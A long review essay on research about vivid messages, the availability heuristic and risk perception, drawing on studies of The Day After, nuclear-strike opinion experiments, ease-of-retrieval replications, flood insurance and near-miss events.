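Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, proposed a different explanation. They noted that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but sometimes makes people more favorable to the message and sometimes less. According to their "availability-valence" hypothesis, a vivid message brings more related thoughts to mind, and its effect depends on whether those thoughts support or contradict the message. A horrifying film about nuclear war might make one viewer think of disarmament and another think of the need for weapons strong enough to deter an attack. Both would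 have found the film vivid, but their average attitude could stay the same.

The question isn't entirely settled, since *Beyond the Obvious* cites several experiments in which vivid information did carry disproportionate weight. But in the identifiable victim research, adding personal details mostly failed to change ratings or gifts, which fits Taylor and Thompson's conclusion.

A defender of vividness could reply that these experiments failed to arouse enough feeling, and that feeling leads people to act. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) provide some support for the second claim. They combined 416 effect sizes from 124 papers on charitable giving, with 74,797 participants. Empathy correlated with giving at r = .25, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. The perceived effectiveness of giving had a somewhat higher correlation, r = .34, which seems encouraging for anyone who wants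 donors to think about results.

That figure combines two kinds of study. In studies that asked people how effective they thought a donation would be, the correlation with giving was .42. In studies that manipulated effectiveness, for instance by telling some people that a charity achieves more, the correlation was .03, with a confidence interval from −.10 to .17. People who already want to give may be inclined to believe that giving works, which would explain why the correlation was higher in the first kind of study. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but give out of empathy.

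The same caution should apply to empathy. Its correlation with giving doesn't prove that making people feel more will make them give more, and Hornsey and colleagues call for more research on causes. Moche and colleagues raised distress in several studies without raising donations. So the Kurdi photograph had a real and very large effect that no one would have expected from laboratory studies.

### *The Day After*

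Giving money to refugees is also rather different from accepting limits on a weapon. The closest thing to a large natural test of whether vividness encourages restraint came on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. The film follows a doctor, a farming family, students and airmen around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after the missiles land, and most of them die. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012). The film was extremely vivid, but its victims were fictional, so it identified no one actually in danger.

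People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected *The Day After* to change minds. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". The nuclear freeze movement, which campaigned to halt the build-up of nuclear weapons, organized viewing parties, vigils and training for members who might appear on television. Conservatives feared the film would spread what the publisher of *National Review* called "an ignorant public hysteria". Psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

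The expected panic did not occur, and telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), which surveyed parents by telephone the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not been very upsetting overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this because they thought young children respond to how things look and older children to what they mean. If that is right, much of the horror came from understanding what a nuclear war would be, and less of it came from the pictures.

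The film did not shift opinion on weapons either. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it, and found no transformation in views of armaments or nuclear war. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new antinuclear movement. The one surprising change was that President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the film implicitly criticized, gained support. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll that found support for a nuclear freeze unchanged. This is quite possibly the same research, since William Adams, a member of the Crossen and Smith team, taught there. Another poll, reported in *Time*, found that more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching.

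Polls in 1982 had already put support for a freeze as high as eight in ten, so it had little room to grow. That may explain part of the null result on the freeze, but it doesn't explain why Reagan gained. The availability-valence hypothesis is one possible explanation, and it fits an example from Overpeck, in which a news programme followed two families who had already demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. Both families thought the film was an argument against deterrence, but one called it a slap in the face to complacent people and the other called it psychological warfare to make Americans disarm.

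Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion from the pollsters because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became a more prominent issue for respondents, and their intentions to take part in antinuclear activities rose, especially among those who had watched. But they also felt more passive about nuclear war, thought survival less likely and less desirable, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Schofield and Pavelchak describe the reaction as depressive.

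Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible, since newspapers and television covered the controversy heavily for weeks. But if viewers and non-viewers changed in similar ways, the images can't have been necessary for those changes, which weakens the study as evidence about vividness. Other events that autumn, such as the dispute over new American missiles in West Germany, could also have contributed. The larger rise in intentions among viewers is stronger evidence that the film itself had an effect. However, people who chose to watch may already have been readier to act, and many more people intend to protest than actually do.

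Together, the surveys suggest that the film and its publicity changed what people thought about and how they felt, but hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. It is less clear how long the change in attention lasted. Six months later, a group of high school students discussed the film for the *New York Times*. One said the film had something to do with why the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote that autumn. Another said friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of it.

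President Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. In the same entry he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the events of autumn 1983, including the film, with a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. It also describes him as already a nuclear abolitionist in private, and the same autumn included a Soviet false alarm and a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders misread as possible preparation for an attack. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing the new missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on missile defence. More than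 a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks. The film may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate later, but the evidence can't isolate its contribution, and it clearly did not produce quick restraint.

### Describing a nuclear strike

In an experiment, unlike with the broadcast, researchers can randomly assign who receives the vivid account. Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Some respondents read nothing about the aftermath. Others read about the damage to buildings and the environment, or about the harm to civilians.

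Among people who had read about the effects on civilians, 14% chose the nuclear strike, compared with 22% of those who had not. The difference was much larger when Koch and Wells asked whether people would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike. Approval was 35% with the information and 67% without it. Voters don't choose the weapon, so the second question is closer to how the public normally influences such decisions.

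According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), people who read about the human harm felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. They also seemed to think about what such a strike would mean for themselves and their own country, so feeling may well have played a part. But Koch and Wells found that some people had supported the nuclear option because they thought it would kill quickly and without suffering. An account of burns and radiation sickness is vivid, but it also corrects that mistake, and the experiment can't show whether the vividness or the correction changed people's minds.

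An experiment that isolates vividness has to keep the information the same. *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024) did this for realism, one aspect of vividness. Participants saw identical details of an international crisis either as plain text or as a realistic mock-up of a presidential tweet, a leaked intelligence document or a newspaper article. One of the three scenarios was a possible nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. The mock-ups generally made little difference to participants' opinions or their memory of the details. This counts against the idea that realism alone persuades, but none of the mock-ups was meant to show suffering, so the study provides little evidence about graphic pictures of victims.

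Other attempts to inform people about nuclear weapons have had mixed results. *Opinion Poll Survey*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, describes an experiment in which some people in Britain and the United States saw infographics about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, before reading fictional news of nuclear strikes. Their support for retaliation was 16% lower than the control group's in the United States and 13% lower in Britain. The Ikeda Center's *Nuclear Disarmament* reports that humanitarian and historical information barely changed opinions about disarmament. It made people slightly more likely to think that abolition would happen, but this effect was only marginally significant.

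One possible reason is that the two surveys asked different questions. CSER's respondents made a decision about a specific strike just after learning of a consequence that few people know about. The Ikeda Center's respondents gave general views on an issue they may already have had an opinion about.

These are all survey effects, and some may disappear once opponents reply. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) tested messages about the legality of nuclear strikes, their military effectiveness and the precedent they would set, and exposed people to counterarguments. Most messages had only "modest and reversible effects". The exception was a warning that American use might encourage adversaries to use nuclear weapons later. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, adds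 that this warning still reduced support after people saw counterarguments, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. Sagan and Valentino did not test vivid descriptions, but a vivid account of burned civilians is partly a moral argument, and Koch and Wells's drop from 67% to 35% would be stronger evidence if it had survived a rebuttal.

Supporters of a nuclear strike would probably reply that it would save soldiers' lives, and Americans do respond to that argument. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes experiments in which nearly 3,000 Americans considered a fictional war with Iran and were told that a nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike as the projected deaths of American troops rose. When respondents were offered both strikes, the smaller one could seem like the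 lesser evil. The researchers did not test whether describing the dying civilians would have prevented this.

Public opinion is only one influence on whether a government uses nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone can order a strike. But officials have worried that vivid knowledge of the weapons' effects would weaken public support. Koch and Wells recount that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supporters of the bomb feared that outrage would make it unusable and played down its effects. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build it, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die.

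Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared the American public with military officers and strategists in preregistered experiments and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or for whom the issue was salient, had views closer to those of the professionals. Logan didn't randomly assign knowledge or salience, so these people may also differ in other ways. But if knowledge and attention do reduce support, people would need them before a crisis, because leaders may then have only minutes to decide.

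## Availability, or judging a risk by what comes to mind

A film about nuclear war might make a war seem more likely to viewers without changing their opinions of nuclear weapons. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) thought many of their readers must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that showed one, much as a crash seems more likely to a driver who has just passed an overturned car. They offered this as an everyday observation and did not test it. Their ten experiments used less dramatic material, such as letters, committees and lists of names, so the claim about disasters depends on how far those results generalize.

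Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people using the availability heuristic judge by the ease with which examples "could be brought to mind", so they don't have to recall any. They may simply sense how hard recall would be, as people can often tell that a puzzle is difficult without solving it. People are good at this. Tversky and Kahneman showed 42 people sets of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from each set in two minutes. Across 16 sets, the average guess correlated .96 with the average number of words people actually made.

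### Letters and famous names

In the best-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. A typical text has twice as many words with K third, like "ask", as words that begin with K. But 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people find it easier to search their memory for words that start with K than for words with K third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

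In another experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 listeners who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 famous people but only 8.4 of the others, even though each list had one more of the others.

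Yudkowsky introduces availability with a study of whether letters such as R appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. He says of this field of research that "the obvious manipulations have already been tried" and the results have held up. The letter study is weak support for that claim. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common in first place than in third, but Tversky and Kahneman tested only letters from the other eight. Someone who knew only that consonants tend to come first would be wrong about all five letters they tested and right about most of the others.

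Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, repeated the task in German with 13 letters, including vowels, and asked about first and second place. They first measured availability directly. One group had ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in a given place, and another group said one such word as fast as possible. On both measures, no letter came more easily in second place, and most came more easily in first. If people judged by ease, they should have judged almost every letter to be more common in first place.

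In three studies with 581 people, estimates of how often letters come first roughly followed the true order, from C, which comes first about 10% of the time, to G, which comes first about 99% of the time. But every estimate was pulled towards the middle. Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted that estimates would move about 70% of the way to 50%, as in an older study of letter frequencies. People would then put a letter that comes first 90% of the time at 62%, and one that comes first 10% of the time at 38%.

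Sedlmeier and colleagues tested letters in second place in German, whereas the original study tested third place in English, and a defender of the heuristic could say that ease of recall means something other than the number of words a person produces in ten seconds. Sedlmeier and colleagues accept that the idea is too vague for anyone to refute every version of it, but they also describe a small English replication by Peter White, which added five consonants that are more common in first place than in third. His participants were right about all five of those, and about three of the original five, including R.

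None of this affects the experiment with the names, where people really did make the predicted mistake. It's less clear why they made it.

### Ease or content

Listeners may have judged by how easily the famous women's names came to mind, or by the names they could remember, more of which were women's. Shelley Taylor pointed out that the second explanation makes the theory rather trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

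Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed an experiment in which the two readings give opposite predictions. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Most people can think of eight or nine without trouble and struggle to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness out of 10. If they went by content, 12 assertive memories should have made them feel more assertive than 6. The averages went the other way:

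| | 6 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive behaviour | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive behaviour | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Schwarz and colleagues concluded that students judged their assertiveness by how hard it was to recall examples, reasoning along the lines of "I can't be that assertive if this is so hard". The pattern narrowly missed significance, but it reappeared, more weakly, among 158 trainee teachers. In a third experiment, 78 students did the task while listening to meditation music that supposedly affected memory. When they could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music, the effect reversed, and those who had recalled 12 examples of their assertiveness rated themselves as more assertive (4.8 out of 9) than those who had recalled 6 (3.9).

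In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 of the studies that followed and found an average correlation of r = .25 in the standard design. Correcting for publication bias cut that by up to a third. In studies that also asked how easy the task felt, the feeling explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also have contributed. People who have to list many examples may, for instance, think of more counterexamples.

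Large replications have given much less support to the ease-of-retrieval effect. David Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated 12 experiments on a national sample, and only the assertiveness study, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed to replicate the assertiveness study with 661 people. They found no effect on witnesses' confidence in identifying a suspect either, although the longer list felt harder in most of their studies. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found no influence of ease on people's likes and dislikes in two preregistered experiments with 392 participants.

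The meta-analysis may have hidden the problem. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog analysis, reran it with more weight on larger studies, and the bias-corrected effect fell to about zero. A new collection of 128 published tests led to the same conclusion. Of those tests, 83% were significant, but the spread of their p-values suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant.

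Replication Index concludes that no empirical support for the effect remains. That seems slightly too strong, because the same analysis identifies some results that may be real. Most of the promising ones concern matters on which people have no settled opinion, such as how expensive a particular shop is. People already have a settled view of how assertive they are, and recalling six or twelve examples may not change it.

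So the ease with which examples come to mind probably has little influence by itself on familiar judgments, but it might have some on unfamiliar ones. If ease were decisive, asking people to list a dozen ways a nuclear war could start would backfire, because they would run out of ideas and decide that war was unlikely. The replications make this less of a worry, but they don't show that a longer list raises people's estimates of the risk.

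### Causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) extended the study of availability from word games to real dangers. The researchers asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 74 people learned the true annual U.S. death toll from one cause as a reference point, then estimated the tolls from the others.

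People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This looks a lot like the pull towards the middle in the letter estimates, and it can be explained without a special theory of memory, because people who are unsure tend to avoid extreme answers. Even after allowing for that pull, people's figures were too high for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, road accidents and cancer, and too low for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease. In Yudkowsky's summary, they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that telling people about the likely sources of bias and asking them to avoid these did not help.

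News coverage was the suspected cause of people's errors in judging how common different causes of death are. Over a year, a local newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. In a follow-up, Barbara Combs and Slovic compared people's errors with the selective reporting in two newspapers and found correlations of .85 and .89. Textbooks have since repeated the conclusion that people exaggerate how common dramatic deaths are because the media do.

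Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that Lichtenstein and colleagues never ran a statistical test of the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes of death. He ran one on their data and on data from two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured media coverage and people's estimates for most of the same causes. He classed 22 causes as dramatic (sensational, violent or often catastrophic) and 17 as undramatic.

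Newspapers gave dramatic causes of death more than their share of coverage in all three countries, but people overestimated those causes only in the original American data. With the three studies pooled, the results were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did. Pachur compared the rank order of the causes rather than the raw numbers, which could miss subtler distortions, and the two newer samples were small (45 and 85 people). Still, most of the other datasets he found, which had only the estimates, showed no overestimation of dramatic causes either.

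The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three studies. The pooled data were about 120 times more likely if this link existed than if it did not. By contrast, they were about six times more likely if there was no link between media coverage and the estimates than if there was one.

The Swiss data came from a 2012 study in which Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared availability with affect, the quick feeling of good or bad discussed earlier. They tested how well three things accounted for people's judgments: cases in their own social circle, cases they remembered from the media, and the feeling that a risk called up. Cases from the social circle accounted for the judgments best overall, and media cases had almost no influence. Feeling had more influence when people rated how risky something seemed,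 or put a value on preventing a death from it, than when they estimated how many people it killed. Someone can therefore give a sensible estimate of deaths from plane crashes and still dread flying.

Judging a risk by the cases among people one knows works quite well for ordinary causes of death. In Pachur's data, ranking causes by the number of cases in people's social circles came closer to the true ranking than ranking them by media coverage. The strategy can't be used to judge the risk of a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, because none has happened. But people who know no victims don't necessarily judge a risk to be zero. Few of the Americans who overestimated deaths from botulism can have known anyone who died of it.

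### Events that have never happened

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for the past to be a guide, people try to construct a scenario, a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable one, they judge the event impossible or very unlikely. If a single story is compelling, the event seems probable.

Tversky and Kahneman found evidence that people's estimates of how many examples exist are swayed by how easily they can construct them. They asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size can be formed from ten people. Choosing two members also chooses the eight to leave out, so there are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight. The participants thought there were more committees of two. Pairs are easy to picture one after another, whereas any two committees of eight share at least six members and are harder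 to tell apart.

People also make errors when they judge a risk by imagining scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to imagine simple scenarios, in which one obvious thing changes and everything else stays the same, and to have trouble thinking of alternatives once they had settled on one. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened, just as residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible.

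He also describes an experiment that points the other way. Before 1983, one group of professional forecasters judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher figures, even though every future that contains both events also contains the break. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. Sedlmeier and colleagues object that errors like this largely disappear when people estimate how many cases out of many fit a description, instead of the probability of one event. That's a fair point about human reasoning in general, but it doesn't help much here, because an unprecedented catastrophe has no set of cases to count.

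By this logic, people give too much weight to a danger that has one vivid story and too little to one that could happen in many undramatic ways. Familiar stories about nuclear war and hostile machines have existed for decades.

Psychologists have tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people, shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine that either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter had won. People who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did. An experiment about a college football season gave a similar result. Both outcomes were familiar, though, and so easy to picture.

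*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reports an experiment that varied how hard an illness was to picture. Students read about an invented illness, Hyposcenia-B, that was supposedly spreading on their campus. One version of the description listed headaches, muscle aches and low energy, and the other listed a vague disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also imagined catching the illness. Compared with students who only read, those who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who imagined the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to.

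If that result is general, asking the public to picture a disaster unlike any other could be worse than saying nothing. But the reverse effect depends on people treating difficulty as information, and that mechanism failed in the large replications of the assertiveness study. In the experiment's favour, the students knew nothing about Hyposcenia-B beforehand and so had no settled opinion of it, and most people are in the same position with an unprecedented catastrophe. The experiment needs a large modern replication before anyone builds a communication strategy on it.

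### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how availability can spread through a society. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which people's statements about a risk make it come to mind more easily for others, who then find it more plausible and say so themselves.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a buried chemical dump may be causing cancer in a town. Most residents can't check this, so they go by what their neighbours seem to believe. When a few start to worry aloud, their neighbours have both an example in mind and other people's apparent judgment to rely on, and some join in. The next listener takes each new voice as further evidence, although most of the speakers know no more than the first few did.

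Reputation then adds to the effect. Once concern is the respectable view, a resident who doubts the story risks looking callous or sympathetic to the chemical company, so they keep quiet or go along. People then agree more in public than they do in private. Activists, journalists and rival firms who understand the process can feed it with well-chosen cases. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs". Politicians eventually respond to the demand for action with new rules, which look like official confirmation that the danger was real.

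Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical waste dump. Residents organized in the late 1970s, the national press covered their campaign, the government moved hundreds of families out, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm to health.

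This argument is hard to test because it rests on case histories. Nobody can rerun Love Canal without the publicity, and a cascade can be hard to tell apart from people learning, a little late, that a danger is real. Frightened residents with no access to the data were not foolish to listen to one another. Pachur's findings also cast doubt on one step in the argument, since people seem to discount media cases when they estimate how often something kills. Yet he accepts that coverage can influence how concerned people are and which issues reach the public agenda, and that may be enough for a cascade. Legislators respond to salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think about and act on, and salience can rise a great deal while estimates of the death toll stay the same.

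The same steps can also keep people from talking about a real danger. If nobody mentions a risk, each person can take the silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, and anyone who does worry has a reason not to be the first to speak.

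## Behaviour after disasters, near misses and quiet years

Most experiments on availability asked people for an estimate, such as how many Americans die of botulism each year. Insuring a house or leaving town before a storm takes money or effort, and people can estimate a risk sensibly and still do nothing about it. Their response also depends on how they learned about the risk. Few people have looked up the odds of the dangers around them, but everyone has lived through years in which most of those dangers caused no harm.

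### Learning the odds by experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options, for small sums of real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half had to learn them by clicking two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which button to play for money.

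In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had clicked. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if the students who clicked gave the rare outcome too little weight.

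The students didn't click very often, which explains much of this. The median was 15 clicks per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also counted for more, since the second half of a student's clicks predicted the final choice 75% of the time and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among someone's most recent experiences, so even people with long experience may underrate it.

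Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. People who lived through those 20 quiet years and judged by experience alone would put the risk at zero. The other 18% of people would have seen at least one disaster and would put the yearly risk at 5% or more. The average of all these estimates would be correct, but most people would see no danger. Because a flood or war affects everyone in a place at once, a whole town can go through the same 20 quiet years, with no resident whose experience suggests a higher risk.

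Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the first experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and, by the same measure, almost zero when both were risky. When one option was safe, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Paying for a precaution is a choice between a safe option and a risky one, since it means accepting a small certain cost to avoid an unlikely large loss.

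Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of trials, people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. But some of the gap remained when researchers made sure that people's samples matched the true odds, so unrepresentative samples can't explain all of it. *The Experience-Experience Gap* suggests that learning from experience may not itself cause the gap. Its participants showed the usual preference for a small chance of a large gain in one learning task, but in another the preference disappeared or reversed, which the researchers attribute to incomplete learning of the possible outcomes.

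These findings don't straightforwardly predict that people will neglect a disaster that has never happened. People can know about such a disaster only from descriptions, and in these experiments people who read about a rare outcome tended to give it too much weight. Outside the laboratory, however, people get the description and also live through years without the disaster. In experiments with repeated choices between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people prefer the certain loss at first, but switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. A warning may therefore have most of its effect when it is new.

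### Flood insurance

Floods are a good test of this outside the laboratory, because Americans decide each year whether to buy flood insurance, which is separate from ordinary home insurance. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the number of policies in each community with 18 years of floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. Purchases rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the next year at 9% above their earlier level. They then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable. In a town where 100 households had insurance before the flood, about 109 would have had it a year later.

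Price can't explain the rise, because the federal government sets the rates and doesn't raise them for people whose homes have flooded. New information is also unlikely to explain it. Communities display maps of their flood zones, and most have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little to what a homeowner could already know. Gallagher calculated how people would revise their estimates of flood risk if they used the whole record since 1958, and the result didn't match what they bought. They seem to give recent floods much more weight than old ones. People also bought about the same amount of insurance after less costly floods as after more costly ones.

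It's less clear whether individuals forget. Some residents who remember a flood move away, and newcomers may never have heard of it. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which supports turnover as an explanation. But if newcomers drove the pattern, purchases should also have jumped more after a flood in counties with many new arrivals, and they did not. Either way, the town as a whole forgets the flood within a decade.

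Television also played a part. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded one bought more insurance too. Their increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. It did not depend on how near the flood was or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. This seems to conflict with Pachur's finding that media cases hardly influence estimates of how many people a danger kills. But insurance purchases, like his participants' ratings of how risky something seemed, may depend more on feeling than such estimates do, which would reconcile the two findings.

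Gallagher notes that most owners pay 30 to 40% more than their expected flood damage, so someone who lets a policy lapse isn't necessarily making a mistake. It is harder to defend buying a policy after a flood and then dropping it, when neither the price nor the underlying risk has changed much. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers the state of Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports that purchases rise after floods but that the increase quickly fades.

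### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision making at Georgetown University, call an event a near miss if it could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment is one example.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked members of the public and experts on risk and natural disasters to make hypothetical decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people with a near miss in their past chose less insurance than people without one, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. The experts made the same choices as the public.

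In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people can read the same event in two ways. If a row of trees happens to stop a mudslide above a house, the owner can conclude that the house is safe there (Dillon's "resilient" reading) or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had stood elsewhere (the "vulnerable" reading). People who take the resilient reading prepare less for the next hazard. Dillon thinks the danger seems less serious to them, although they don't change their estimate of how likely a disaster is.

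In two later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) found that a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, and that this optimism explained why they took fewer precautions. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not change.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, present near misses as able to make people either more or less cautious. But AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a research summary from an American workplace health association, reports that people given the vulnerable reading, that luck prevented an accident, take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. The 2015 experiments fit this summary, since people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than both of those groups. On this evidence,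 stressing luck removes the false reassurance but adds no extra caution. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that alarming AI incidents will act as warning shots and prompt stronger safeguards.

Field studies have more mixed results than hypothetical ones. In 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that season. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that found no "cry wolf" effect, since the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

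de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while forecasters expected the storm to strike their neighbourhoods. Dorian never made landfall in Florida, and when the researchers questioned 255 of the same households months later, people worried less about flooding than they had during the threat. That is weak evidence of false reassurance, because worry would fall once any storm had passed. To test for it, the researchers would have needed to know how worried people were before Dorian, or how worried similar people were who had never been in its path.

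Organizations may be as prone to this as households. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. Tinsley has since written that near misses often precede man-made disasters, and blames basic psychology as well as bad leadership for the failure to act on them. Hindsight may partly explain why near misses so often appear to precede disasters, since investigators look for earlier warnings after a disaster, while a near miss that prompted a fix leaves no disaster to investigate.

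### Disasters that compete for attention

Even a real disaster may have little effect on people whose attention is elsewhere. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied which of about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 received relief from the United States. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more relief, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that coverage increases relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which leaves less room in the news for the disaster but doesn't change how badly its victims need help.

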